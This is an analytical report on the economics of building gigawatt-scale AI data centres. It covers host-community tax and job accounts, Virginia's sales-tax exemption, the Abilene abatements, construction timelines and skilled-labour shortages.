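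Google puts each rack of 64 chips into use as soon as technicians have installed and tested it, which shortens the time that new machines stand idle. This works best when the racks can run separate jobs, because a job that needs the whole cluster cannot start until the last rack is ready.

New hardware also brings new faults. *SIGMA* (2025), a study of training on recently introduced AI chips, describes frequent disruptions that often required experts to read the logs. At Lablup's site, some of the software did not yet support the B200 when training began. Starting a job on 60 servers took more than eight hours because of a storage problem that had not appeared in tests on two to four servers. Engineers from several companies cut the startup time to less than eight minutes. An operator should therefore expect more repairs and more specialist work in the first months after a refresh, when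 the contractors are busy with the next hall.

### Disposing of the old machines

If each rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, a full refresh removes roughly 7,300 tonnes of equipment. Taking it away would require about as many lorries as delivering the original racks did, a small number compared with the construction traffic for the campus.

A working server is worth most if it is reused. The owner can move it to a site with less demanding work or sell it to a smaller company. The owner can also keep some servers for parts, which helps when the manufacturer stops making them. But resale prices may fall sharply if several large owners replace the same generation of servers at once, and a buyer needs suitable power and liquid cooling to run a complete rack.

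Specialist recyclers can recover copper, aluminium and precious metals from discarded hardware. Before the servers leave the site, the operator has to wipe or shred the drives, which may contain customers' data or copies of valuable models. Used coolant needs separate treatment because it can contain glycol and chemicals that prevent corrosion, and a small sewage works may not be able to accept it. Backup batteries need fire-safe storage and transport. A county's agreement with the developer can require a disposal plan and a bond to pay for removal if the owner goes out of business and abandons the machines.

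## Weighing what the host community gains and pays

A host community can compare its gains and costs from a data centre over 20 years, roughly the life of the buildings. The comparison should count what changes for people who already live there. If an electrician comes from another state and goes home afterwards, the community gains only from what she spends during her stay.

### A 20-year account

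The example is the standard 1 GW campus near a city of 130,000. In this example, the city and county together tax property at 1 per cent of its value a year, excluding school taxes, and waive 85 per cent of this tax for ten years. The operator replaces the $20 billion of computers every five years, so on average they are worth half that. The $9 billion of land, buildings and utility works loses its value evenly over 20 years.

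- years 1–10: ($10 billion + $6.75 billion) × 1% × 15% = $25 million a year
- years 11–20: ($10 billion + $2.25 billion) × 1% = $123 million a year
- total collected: $1.5 billion
- total forgone: $1.4 billion

| Entry | Over 20 years | Effect on existing residents |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax after the abatement | +$1,500 million | gain |
| Higher pay for residents who work at the campus | +$100 million | gain |
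| Higher pay for residents during construction | +$30 million | gain |
| Local wages and profits from purchases | +$110 million | gain |
| Electricity payments | 0 | pay for the supply |
| Fire crews and other services | −$40 million | cost |
| Road repairs | −$20 million | cost, unless the developer pays |
| Higher rents | −$30 million | another $70 million passes from tenants to local landlords |

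The estimates here rest on assumptions that a county should replace with its own figures. Half of the 400 permanent staff are existing residents who earn $25,000 a year more than before. Residents also do 15 per cent of the construction work, for an extra $24,000 a year each. Local firms supply a tenth of the parts and services for power and cooling, visiting builders each spend $20,000 a year in the area besides rent, and 30 per cent of this money stays as local wages and profits. Large changes to these assumptions would not alter the main result, because the entries other than tax add up to a net gain of $150 million, a tenth of the tax revenue.

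The tax revenue is uncertain, because more than four-fifths of it arrives in the second decade. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, the $1.5 billion is worth about $0.8 billion at the start. If the operator closed the campus after ten years, the host would have collected only $250 million. In a state that exempts computers from property tax, the host would collect about $330 million over 20 years.

Higher rents are mostly a transfer between residents. If the city's 20,800 tenant households pay an average of $200 a month more for two years, they lose $100 million. Landlords gain the same amount, though a third of them live elsewhere under the table's assumptions. Tenants can therefore suffer serious harm even when the net loss is small, so the council needs to look at their losses separately. Rising house prices have a similar effect, since the next buyer pays for the owner's gain.

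Forgone tax is a loss only if the campus would have come without the abatement. The abatement increases expected revenue if:

chance of losing the project without it > forgone tax ÷ full tax

In the example, the chance would have to exceed 1.4 ÷ 2.9, or 48 per cent. With the 5 per cent discount rate, this threshold rises to 59 per cent because the full tax payments come late. Over the first decade alone, it is 85 per cent.

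The campus pays about $370 million a year for electricity, but most of this covers the cost of supplying it. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's audit commission, found that data centres there were paying their full cost of service. It also estimated that growing demand from the state's whole data centre industry could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. That would be $9 to $23 million a year for a city with 52,000 households, though a single campus would account for only part of it.

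Tax revenue from data centres can lower residents' tax bills instead of paying for better services. In East Wenatchee, which has a cluster of data centres, the property tax rate on one parcel fell from $9.82 per $1,000 of value in 2023 to $7.82 in 2025, according to the Washington State Department of Revenue (2025). That would save the owner of a $300,000 home $600 a year. The department attributes the drop to the value that the data centres added to the tax rolls.

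### Evidence on local jobs, wages and house prices

The economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright studied how a large data centre affects the local economy. They linked about 1,500 American sites to federal employment and wage records from 2003 to 2024. Counties that attracted data centres were already growing faster than others, so a simple comparison would credit the data centres with growth that began before they arrived. Bahar and Wright therefore compared these places with areas where companies had announced 52 projects and then cancelled them.

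The revised results in *New evidence on data center employment effects*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, show that data-processing employment rose by 56 per cent over the first decade after a large data centre opened, and telecommunications employment by 43 per cent. In a typical county, these increases amount to only 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change, while house prices rose by 2 to 5 per cent. Telecommunications jobs grew only around hyperscale sites, probably because these need fast fibre connections and people to run them.

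An earlier version, Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (5 May 2026), reported more favourable results. It compared each county with a weighted mix of other counties that had similar past employment.

| | May version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | about 770 | about 1,500 |
| Compared with | a mix of similar counties | areas with cancelled projects |
| Employment | all private jobs up 4–5%, information jobs up 22% | data processing up 56%, telecommunications up 43% |
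| Jobs in a typical county | 4,400 in all, including 500 in information | 100–200 |
| Wages | up about 3% | unchanged |
| House prices | no clear change | up 2–5% |

The job totals cover different sectors, but the wage gain disappeared when the sample and comparison group changed, so it was never a reliable finding. Anyone quoting the study needs to know which version the figures come from. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says donations do not influence its findings.

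Places where a project was cancelled make a better comparison than ordinary counties because a company had already considered them suitable, but the reason it withdrew can bias the results. If the utility couldn't supply the power, or the area's prospects had worsened, the place might have grown slowly anyway, and the comparison would overstate the benefits of data centres. If residents of a prosperous area drove the company away, the comparison could understate them. The fairest cases are good sites that a company dropped because of trouble elsewhere in its business, but 52 cancellations cannot include many of each kind. Developers also use shell companies and non-disclosure agreements, so some abandoned plans never become public.

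A gigawatt campus is also far larger than most of the sites in the study. According to the May version, a typical hyperscale campus draws 100 to 500 MW and employs 50 to 200 people. The study's records end before any part of the Abilene campus was running. A campus with 400 staff should add more jobs than the typical site, though fewer per megawatt. Its effect on housing could also be much sharper. The average rise of 2 to 5 per cent in house prices is a poor guide to rents during two years of intense construction, and rents in Abilene rose by far more.

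In a companion note to the May version, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026), Bahar and Wright conclude that the increase in data-processing jobs reflects the operator's own staff. The campus payroll therefore already includes most of these jobs, and a planner who adds the increase to the payroll would count them twice.

Other researchers disagree about whether there is any net gain in jobs. In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, Hicks compared Texas counties before and after data centres opened and found no statistically significant increase in information jobs. The data centres did add jobs, but other information jobs in the same counties declined, perhaps partly because companies had reclassified the same workers. He did find about 195 extra jobs in non-residential building for each opening.

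Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, found a more positive result for 1995 to 2020. They predicted each county's data centre growth from its distance to old fibre routes and its share of the nation's urban college population in 1980, combined with the industry's growth abroad. Employment, house prices and electricity prices rose with data centre growth. In a later abstract, Alvarez and colleagues add that the effect on construction is strongest early on and that electricity prices rise later. But well-connected counties with many graduates probably gained from the internet in other ways too, so this method could wrongly attribute some of that growth to data centres.

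None of these studies supports a forecast of thousands of permanent jobs around one campus. It is safer to base the estimate on the 400 people who work there.

### Virginia's record and the cost per job

Virginia has the best public data because it has the largest concentration of data centres and requires their owners to report jobs and investment. Data centre representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors, compared with 1,500 people on site at the height of construction. JLARC estimates that the industry contributes 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy, mostly through construction. Much of this contribution would disappear if companies stopped building data centres, even if all the existing ones stayed open.

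Local tax revenue lasts longer. In the five localities with mature markets, data centres provided from less than 1 per cent to 31 per cent of local revenue, depending on the size of the market and the tax rate. Prince William County's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025) lists data centre revenue of $293.7 million for the tax year, up 77 per cent from the year before. A county that depends on this revenue needs a reserve, because computers lose taxable value quickly and revenue can fall if owners delay replacing them.

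The state pays for much of this local gain. Virginia exempts data centre equipment from sales tax, which saved operators $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year and $1.94 billion in 2025. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) gives the 2025 figure, based on unaudited reports from operators. The cost per job depends mainly on which jobs the calculation includes.

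| Jobs included | Exempted tax per job |
|---|---|
| All jobs that JLARC credits to the exemption, including construction | $12,000 |
| Data centre jobs plus the additional jobs they support | $62,000 |
| Data centre jobs only | $207,000 |
| Data centre jobs added in 2025 | $1.2 million |

The first row is based on JLARC's estimate of 84 jobs per $1 million, reported in a column by Cardinal News (2026), and the others on the tax department's 2025 data. This cost recurs every year for existing jobs because operators keep replacing equipment. During the abatement, the standard campus's host would forgo $142 million a year in local tax, or $356,000 per permanent job. A county that mainly wants jobs has cheaper ways to get them, while one that wants tax revenue should judge the deal by how much it will collect.

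The state recovers only 48 cents of each dollar it exempts, a loss of 52 cents. According to beSpacific's *Cloudy Data, Costly Deals*, other states that have calculated their return lose 52 to 70 cents per dollar. The Cardinal News column argues that the exemption is a good investment because each dollar generates $6.10 of personal income, but that income goes to workers, some of whom would have had other jobs.

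Adding local revenue reverses the result. The tax department compares $3.2 billion of exemptions over two years with $5.3 billion of state and local revenue, of which $3.6 billion goes to localities. This comparison probably makes the exemption look better than it is. The revenue total combines two overlapping five-year periods, and the model treats existing jobs as saved in each, so tax on the same job can be counted twice.

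The comparison also assumes that 90 per cent of the investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, an estimate that JLARC made in 2019. On the department's figures, the exemption increases total revenue only if that share is above 75 per cent. Researchers in Georgia attributed 30 per cent of the state's data centres to its tax break, according to the Washington Examiner's *30% of Georgia’s data centers traced to 2018 tax break*. If the share were also 30 per cent in Virginia, the state and its localities would have collected almost $4 billion more without the exemption.

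Both percentages are estimates, because nobody can observe where a company would have built under different rules. Data centre companies told JLARC that the exemption mattered to them, but they have a financial interest in saying so. Most competing states also offer an exemption, so a state that ended its own while others kept theirs could lose projects, even if tax breaks add little to construction nationwide.

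In June 2026, after months of deadlock, Virginia's lawmakers kept the exemption but added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). The legislature approved the governor's final budget amendments on 29 June (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, 2026). The tax would cost the standard campus $67 million a year, before any refund under the state's $600 million annual cap. The money would go to the state, so a host county would still need its own agreement.

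### Rival estimates from campaigners and the industry

National estimates of data centre employment range from 23,000 to more than a million.

| Estimate | Direct jobs | Method | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food & Water Watch | as few as 23,000 | applies Virginia's jobs per megawatt to the whole country | campaigns for a national halt to construction |
| PwC | 603,000 | counts a broad federal category of data-processing and hosting firms | the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, commissioned it |
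| NetChoice | over 1 million | gives none in its fact sheet | trade association of technology companies |

The strongest criticism of the PwC figure in Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Jobs* (2026) is that Virginia has about a third of the country's data centre capacity but only 4 per cent of jobs in the category PwC used. That category includes many firms that do not run data centres. NetChoice's *Data Centers Provide Americans With Good Jobs* counts 4.5 jobs elsewhere for each direct job, whereas the Virginia tax department's figures imply about 2.4.

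The campaigners' estimate of about 7,600 jobs in Virginia in 2024 is credible, as it is close to the 7,955 that operators reported to the state for that fiscal year. Their national figure is probably too low, because smaller and older sites in other states may employ more people per megawatt. But it is a better guide to a large AI campus than the industry's totals. Virginia's ratio is about 150 jobs per 100 MW, and the standard campus would have only 40.

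Food & Water Watch also calculates that private investment in recent Virginia data centres has come to $54 million per permanent job. For a $30 billion campus with 400 staff, it would be $75 million. A higher figure also means more taxable property per worker, which can be an advantage for a county that taxes computers.

The industry has a stronger case on public services. A release on PRWeb claims that data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, pay $26 in tax for every dollar of local services they need, and $13 in Prince William County. In the 20-year account, the standard campus pays about $25 for each dollar of services and road repairs, despite the abatement. The ratio would be much lower in the first two years, when the county has the construction traffic and emergency calls but little of the tax.

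### The Abilene account

In 2025 Abilene's council approved a series of property tax abatements, most of them at 85 per cent. The agreements that Chow reviewed require at least $3 billion of investment and more than 400 employees at $57,600 a year, an annual payroll of about $23 million. The city documents that Bloomberg saw had required only 57 employees.

Forecasts of the tax revenue differ by a factor of five. The Development Corporation of Abilene predicted more than $22 million a year for 20 years, or $440 million, after the abatements. According to Quartz, City Manager Robert Hanna estimated about $90 million over the same period, or $4.5 million a year. The two forecasts may cover different amounts of property. At an assumed city tax rate of 0.75 per cent, 15 per cent of the tax on the $3 billion minimum investment would be $3.4 million a year. Raising $22 million a year would take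 nearly $20 billion of taxable property, which is plausible only if that property includes most of the computers. The higher forecast could also include taxes that go to the county and other local bodies.

Abilene needs $110 million of street repairs but budgeted $7 million for them. The new revenue could pay for the repairs in five years at $22 million a year, but it would take more than 24 years at $4.5 million. Crusoe and Oracle expect the finished campus to bring in up to a third as much as the city's property tax budget for 2025. At that level, one project would provide about a quarter of the enlarged total, and the city's budget would be vulnerable if the owners closed it or won a lower valuation.

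Doug Peters, the head of the chamber of commerce, told Chow that sales tax revenue in 2025 was already 40 per cent above the average for the previous four years, which he attributed to data centre workers. Some of this increase would have happened without the project. If revenue normally grew by 4 per cent a year, it would have been 10 per cent above that average anyway, and actual revenue was about 27 per cent higher than that.

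Officials argued that the project would have gone elsewhere without the abatements. At a council meeting in February 2025, Brian Yates described the choice as $4 million or nothing, since the full $12 million in tax was not available. If he was right, the abatement was clearly worthwhile, provided that $4 million a year covered the city's costs. On his figures, the abatement increased expected revenue if the chance of losing the project without it was above two-thirds.

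Timothy Bartik, an economist who studies business incentives, is among those who question such claims. He told Chow that data centres may bring some fiscal benefits but that the industry is "vastly overstating them". The revised Brookings results support his doubt. In counties with hyperscale sites, incentives were worth only about 2 per cent of construction investment, and power, land and fibre determined where the centres were built.

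For the standard campus, the whole ten-year abatement is worth $1.4 billion, about what 79 days of delay would cost at $18 million a day. A developer that could get power in Abilene six months sooner than anywhere else would therefore have had good reason to come without the abatement. If another town could have supplied power just as soon, the tax offer could have decided where the developer built. A council can test a developer's claim that it needs the abatement by asking it to name the rival site and show when power would be available there.

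### The fall in work after construction

The standard campus employs 6,700 workers during construction and 400 permanent staff afterwards, a drop of 94 per cent. Other projects also lose most of their jobs once construction ends. Quartz reports that Meta expects to keep about 500 of roughly 5,000 jobs in Louisiana. Microsoft's campus in La Porte, Indiana, keeps a larger share, with up to 600 permanent jobs after 2,000 in construction. In Georgia, data centres supported 28,350 construction-related jobs and 5,471 operations jobs in 2025, according to WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*.

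Most of the builders will look for their next job elsewhere. In the city example, about 1,000 of them are local. If the campus hires 200 of these, the other 800 must return to ordinary construction work, probably for less pay, or travel to another data centre. Cafés, hotels and suppliers that expanded for the boom lose customers at the same time. Building a large campus in stages gives these businesses longer to adjust, but can also encourage them to borrow and expand further.

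A city should treat the extra sales tax as temporary. If it collects $10 million more a year during construction and uses the money to hire 100 people, it will have to cut those jobs or raise other taxes when the builders leave. Spending the same money on street repairs would not commit the city to a permanent expense.

### Terms a host can negotiate

A host community has the most influence before it approves the rezoning and the tax agreement. Once construction has begun, the community can do little more than enforce what it has signed.

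**Impact fees.** The companies behind the Saline campus promised $14 million, or $10 million per gigawatt. In the 20-year account, services and roads cost $60 million, so a payment at that rate would cover only a sixth of the cost. A host community can ask for a fee at the start of construction, yearly payments afterwards, and a separate commitment to repair the haul roads.

A housing fund could go further than Laramie County's new rule on temporary housing by paying for rent support and permanent homes. In the city example, compensating tenants for the full $100 million of extra rent would cost the developer less than a six-day delay would. The money has to be available before the first large crews arrive, because new homes take too long to build if work starts only after rents begin to rise.

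Abilene collects 15 per cent of the tax throughout the first decade. A host could instead phase out the abatement, waiving 85 per cent of the tax for three years, 50 per cent for the next three and 20 per cent for the last four. On the standard campus, this would raise about $830 million in the first decade instead of $250 million. A developer may reply that a neighbouring county has offered a larger tax break. Five neighbouring localities in Virginia dealt with this by setting the same tax rate on data centre computers, $1.25 per $100 of value (Fredericksburg Free Press, 2024).

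According to Quartz, a job counts towards Abilene's minimum of 57 only if it provides at least 1,600 hours of work a year and health cover, and pays at least 110 per cent of the county's average manufacturing wage. These conditions are useful, but 57 jobs of 1,600 hours equal only about 46 full-time jobs of 2,000 hours. The AI Now Institute's *Provide High-Quality, Stable, and Local Jobs*, a guide for local campaigners, also recommends local hiring and direct employment by the operator. Direct employment makes jobs easier to count, though it may not suit specialist repairs.

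**Payment if the project stops or falls short.** *JLARC: Data centers received $2.7B in state tax cuts* (JoJack, 2025) reports that Virginia cancelled, reduced or recovered $258 million of business grants between 2015 and 2024 because projects had stopped or missed their targets. Only 28 per cent of the companies that received grants met their job goals, while 63 per cent met their investment goals. A host community should therefore expect fewer jobs than promised, even when the buildings go up as planned. Reducing each year's tax abatement in line with that year's jobs is easier than recovering money later. To cover an early closure, the contract can set a minimum yearly payment backed by a parent company or a bank, because the local company that signed the agreement may have no assets beyond the project.

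## Judging how fast large clusters can be built

A campus needs labour, power, equipment, permits, chips and money, and it can run at full power only when the last of these is ready. Analysts can check an announced opening date by estimating the date each input would allow if everything else were in place, then taking the latest.

### Finding the binding constraint

Suppose builders break ground on the standard 1 GW campus in January 2027. The lead times here are illustrative, but those for transformers and the grid fall within the ranges given earlier.

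| Input | Assumption | Full campus could run by |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | granted before work starts | no delay |
| Money | lenders commit the full $30 billion | no delay |
| AI chips | ordered in January 2027, a year to arrive, five months to install | June 2028 |
| Large transformers | ordered in January 2026, 2.5 years to arrive, three months to install | October 2028 |
| Labour | 8,000 person-years, average workforce of 4,000 | January 2029 |
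| Grid connection | three years from a contract signed in January 2027 | January 2030 |

The grid connection comes last, so the full campus opens in January 2030. Hiring more electricians would not bring that date forward. Even with an average of only 3,000 workers, the contractors would finish in 32 months, by September 2029, and still have to wait for the grid connection.

If the developer instead builds its own gas plant and has it running by October 2028, labour becomes the binding constraint, and the same shortage of workers delays the campus by eight months. People who disagree about whether labour slows construction often have different projects in mind.

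Even the latest date is too optimistic, because any of the six inputs can slip. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being ready on time, and the risks are independent, the chance that all six are ready on time is 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. In practice the risks overlap, since a shortage of electricians, for example, delays both the substation and the data halls. The true chance is therefore somewhere between 26 and 80 per cent.

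Money has not been the main obstacle so far. An August 2026 case study of the AI developer Anthropic, included in Epoch AI's research overview *AI data centers*, found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. But in June Epoch AI estimated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that spend more than they take in have to borrow or use their reserves, so a change in lenders' willingness to lend would affect construction faster than it used to.

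Equipment makers need decades to recover the cost of a transformer or turbine factory. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the economics of AI construction, argues that at usual margins such factories are worth building only if demand from AI lasts 10 to 30 years. A supplier that doubts that demand will last that long will let its waiting list grow instead of adding capacity.

### Observed building speed

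In November 2025 Epoch AI reported that the large American sites it tracked would take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. None had reached 1 GW by then, so every figure was partly a forecast. The one-year figure was xAI's own plan for Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee.

Epoch AI also forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW. The next table compares those forecasts with its later data, using Epoch AI's usual ratios to convert IT power to facility power.

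| Site | Forecast in November 2025 | Passed 1 GW | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months late |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville | March 2026 (borderline) | not by late November | at least 8 months |
| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | not by late November | at least 6 months |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months late |

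All five missed their dates, even though the first was only about two months away when Epoch AI made the forecast. Fayetteville, which Epoch AI now lists as Fairwater Atlanta, may not have been delayed. Its 636 MW of IT power corresponds to about 760 MW of facility power, and Epoch AI may have overestimated how large the site would be. Prometheus, in Ohio, more clearly fell behind. In September, Epoch AI expected it to have 785 MW of IT power by the end of October, but in late November Epoch AI put it at 676 MW.

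The Abilene date needs some caution too. Epoch AI had projected that the whole campus would be running from 1 November. Its 6 November ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), listed the full 824 MW of IT power as operating, but that may mean only that the projected date had passed.

Colossus 2 reached 1 GW about 15 months after work began, instead of the planned 12. Abilene took about 29 months from the first land clearing. For a campus that has already broken ground, two to two and a half years is a reasonable central estimate, and an estimate under 18 months needs unusually good evidence.

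These times exclude the years a developer spends buying land, rezoning it and negotiating for power. Epoch AI counts from when crews visibly clear land or begin building, or when local permits show that they have. It assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless images show that cooling or power equipment is missing. It expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and its dates within six months, about 80 per cent of the time. A delay of two to four months at one site could therefore be a measurement error. Error is a less likely explanation for delays at all five sites, because if early and late were equally likely, the chance of five late sites would be 1 in 32.

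Smaller projects have been getting faster. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, reviewed 138 American projects scheduled to open in 2025. Its *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reports that the median build was five months shorter than older planning models assumed, and that large projects finished as quickly as small ones. SynMax credits standard designs, factory-built power equipment and closer control of supply chains.

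The fastest project in SynMax's sample was one of Meta's. Crews began clearing land on 27 April 2025 and put up the first structures eight weeks later. Meta installed GPUs in weatherproof fabric tents, with prefabricated power and cooling, before the permanent buildings were ready. Meta's 11 projects took longer on average than the industry's, so the speed came from the method rather than the company. SynMax excludes the tents from its median because they carry more operational risk.

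The 138 projects have a combined capacity of 9 GW, an average of about 65 MW each. SynMax's finding about size is therefore based on small and medium-sized projects, or single phases of bigger ones, and cannot show that a 1 GW campus takes no longer to build than a 100 MW building. At Abilene, the first building took 16 months and the whole campus took almost twice as long.

### How fast the largest site has grown

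Forecasters of AI progress will also want to know how large the biggest site can become. In August 2024 the largest was Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, with 237 MW of IT power. By June 2026 it was Colossus 2, with 946 MW. Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the six record sizes in that period and found that the record doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold each year. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the doubling time is 8 to 13 months.

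The growth rate is estimated from only six data points, and two of them are New Carlisle exceeding its own earlier size. When Epoch AI varied the dates and sizes to allow for measurement error, the estimate ranged from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold a year.

The record has since kept close to the trend. Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW in late November 2026, and the curve through the six earlier records reaches about 1,400 MW at that date. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have 1,531 MW in February 2027, still roughly on trend, but the next three records fall well short:

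| Expected record | Date | IT power | Trend at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Hyperion | January 2028 | 1,676 MW | 3,400 MW |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | March 2028 | 1,925 MW | 4,000 MW |
| Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | May 2028 | 2,263 MW | 4,600 MW |

If these projections are right, the doubling time lengthens to about 20 months. Epoch AI calls this at most weak evidence of a slowdown, because it rests on only five projected points, whose sizes and dates are uncertain. It believes its data include most of the sites that will set records through 2028. A site built as fast as Colossus 2 could still set a record in mid-2028 if it broke ground in early 2027, but one that takes as long as Abilene would have had to start by the end of 2025.

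Computing capacity has grown faster than electrical power because newer chips do more with each watt, so a slowdown in power need not mean an equal slowdown in computing. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for a single site's computing capacity had doubled every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year). It expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. After that, it expected QTS Cedar Rapids, in Iowa, and Hyperion to bring the record back towards the trend.

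### Are there enough workers in the country?

At 10 GW of new data centres a year, the CSIS coefficients give:

- data centres: 10,000 MW × 5 = 50,000 workers
- power plants, if all the generation is new: 10,000 MW × 6 = 60,000 workers
- electricians within the data centre total: 10,000 MW × 0.9 = 9,000

The 110,000 workers are 1.4 per cent of the roughly 8 million construction workers in the United States, and the 9,000 electricians are 1.1 per cent of the country's roughly 800,000 electricians. At Abilene's higher rates (8 person-years per MW and twice as many electricians), the shares are still only about 2 per cent. These calculations exclude electricians who build the power plants.

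Ten gigawatts a year is also close to what the country already builds. SynMax estimates that the United States added about 11 GW in 2025, so most of the workforce for that pace already exists. Rapid growth would be harder to staff. If national construction grew as fast as the largest site, 10 GW a year would become 53 GW after two years. At Abilene's staffing rates, that would take 740,000 workers, including those building power plants, or 9 per cent of the construction workforce. National construction need not grow that fast, but the example shows how quickly data centres could come to need a large share of construction workers.

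CSIS estimates how many skilled workers the country will need by 2030 beyond the normal growth of the trades. It uses three scenarios, each modelled on an earlier technology boom.

| Scenario | What happens to investment | Extra workers by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-com boom | peaks in 2025, then falls back | about 63,000 |
| Personal computers | grows until 2028, then steadies | more than 100,000 |
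| Second Industrial Revolution | keeps growing through 2030 | more than 140,000 |

The first scenario is already out of date. By the first quarter of 2026, spending on AI data centres, hardware and networks had doubled as a share of American GDP, to 1.4 per cent, according to Epoch AI.

The highest scenario involves 50 GW of new power capacity by 2030. If an equal capacity of data centres were built over five years, CSIS's coefficients would give an average of 110,000 workers, which is consistent with a total of 140,000 in the busiest years. Using Abilene's rate for the data centres would raise the average to 140,000, so the peak would be higher than that.

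CSIS cut its projection from 80 GW to 50 GW, partly because AI chips are in use only about 60 per cent of the time. It reasons that operators must therefore buy more chips for the same output, which leaves less money for expansion. But crews build for a site's full capacity however much the chips are used. If companies respond to idle chips by raising more money, the original 80 GW may be more accurate, and using it would raise the labour estimate by 60 per cent.

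OpenAI's forecast is far higher. The company told the White House in October 2025 that building data centres and energy infrastructure would take 20 per cent of the current US skilled trades workforce over five years, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Says US Needs an Army of Construction Workers, Electricians* (2025). That is a million people if the workforce numbers about 5 million, though the total depends on which trades are included. At CSIS's rates, a million people working for one year would build about 90 GW of data centres with their power plants.

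OpenAI was then planning nearly 7 GW in its Stargate programme, which would take about 77,000 person-years on the same basis. It was also urging the government to support 100 GW of new energy capacity a year, which would occupy 600,000 workers every year, so the energy programme probably accounts for most of the 20 per cent. OpenAI was asking for public support, so it also had a reason to present the need as large. The 20 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to the labour needed for data centres alone.

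### How a local shortage can stop a project

National totals don't show whether enough electricians live near a site. The US has 800,000 electricians among 340 million people, so a typical city of 130,000 has about 300. Judging by Abilene, a 1 GW campus needs about 1,500 electrical workers at the peak of construction. Even if every local electrician joined the project, the contractor would have to bring in about 1,200 more.

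Developers make the shortage worse by choosing the same places. Fifteen of the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers are in Texas. Two campuses in the small city of Abilene and one in neighbouring Shackelford County together have about 4 GW of facility power. If construction peaked at all three at the same time, they would need 6,000 electrical workers, equivalent to 8 per cent of the perhaps 73,000 electricians in Texas.

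Workers can travel to a site, but not always immediately. They may have a job to finish, a family to consider or nowhere to live nearby. State licensing rules can also prevent an electrician from working in another state, so CSIS recommends that states recognise each other's licences. It expects specialised workers to be fairly mobile over time but thinks local shortages could cause delays in the meantime.

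### The case that labour delays projects

An electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, so higher pay cannot produce newly trained electricians in time for a two-year project. CSIS reports that federal forecasters expect the number of electricians to grow by 9 per cent between 2024 and 2034, or about 7,000 a year. The same forecast includes 81,000 openings a year, but most of these are to replace people who retire or change jobs. Adding 9,000 to 18,000 electricians to data centre work would use up about one to two and a half years of the trade's net growth.

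Many experienced workers are also near retirement. CSIS gives two figures for the share of construction workers aged 55 or over, nearly one-fifth and 25 per cent. The median age is about 42, and many leave in their late fifties because the work is physically hard.

Training more people requires teachers, who come from the same trades. An electrician with data centre experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year on site, but many teaching jobs pay $50,000 to $70,000. A well-equipped training centre can cost $5 to $10 million. CSIS thinks that apprenticeship programmes would have to grow by at least half by 2030 in its highest scenario. Developers will mostly take workers from each other if they all raise wages before these programmes expand.

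### The case that developers can find the workers

A developer can hire electricians away from other work even if the total number doesn't grow. Labour accounts for only about 5 per cent of the standard campus's budget, so doubling every worker's pay would add $1.6 billion to a $30 billion project. Few other employers could match that pay. Hiring 10,000 electricians this way would reduce the number available to the rest of the country by just over 1 per cent.

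The workforce at Abilene more than doubled in four months, from fewer than 3,000 in July 2025 to about 7,000 in November, with electrical crews from 37 states. Training new electricians also delays construction less than its length suggests, because apprentices work around 2,000 hours a year on site while they train. They cannot do everything a qualified electrician can, but a crew can include several of them.

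Prefabrication moves some of the work to factories where labour is easier to find. The savings documented so far are only a few per cent of total hours, which helps but is too little to end a labour shortage. SynMax's build times are better evidence against a severe national shortage. They fell in 2025 although developers were hiring for many projects at once, and a severe shortage should have made them longer.

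Labour shortages are more likely to affect which projects are late than to stop the largest ones. A rich developer with a tight deadline can outbid other employers for workers, delaying smaller data centres, factories and houses instead. Outbidding works less well when several rich developers build in the same area, because they all value time highly. It will also work less well each year if construction keeps growing faster than the number of skilled tradespeople.

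### The dispute over Stargate's schedule

Bloomberg reported that Oracle's data centres for OpenAI were delayed, partly by labour shortages, but Oracle says they are on schedule. Satellite images have since provided more evidence about the schedule.

SynMax, working with the Financial Times, estimated that many data centres due in 2026 would be more than three months late. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, images of the Shackelford campus in Texas from early April 2026 showed six cleared plots for ten planned buildings, with construction on only one. Developers had said they would deliver in the second half of 2026. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year, but considered 2027 more realistic. It also saw one building under construction at a 1.2 GW site in Milam County, Texas.

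OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, which is developing the Milam site, all denied that the projects were late. SB Energy said Milam was on course to be one of the fastest-built data centres of its kind.

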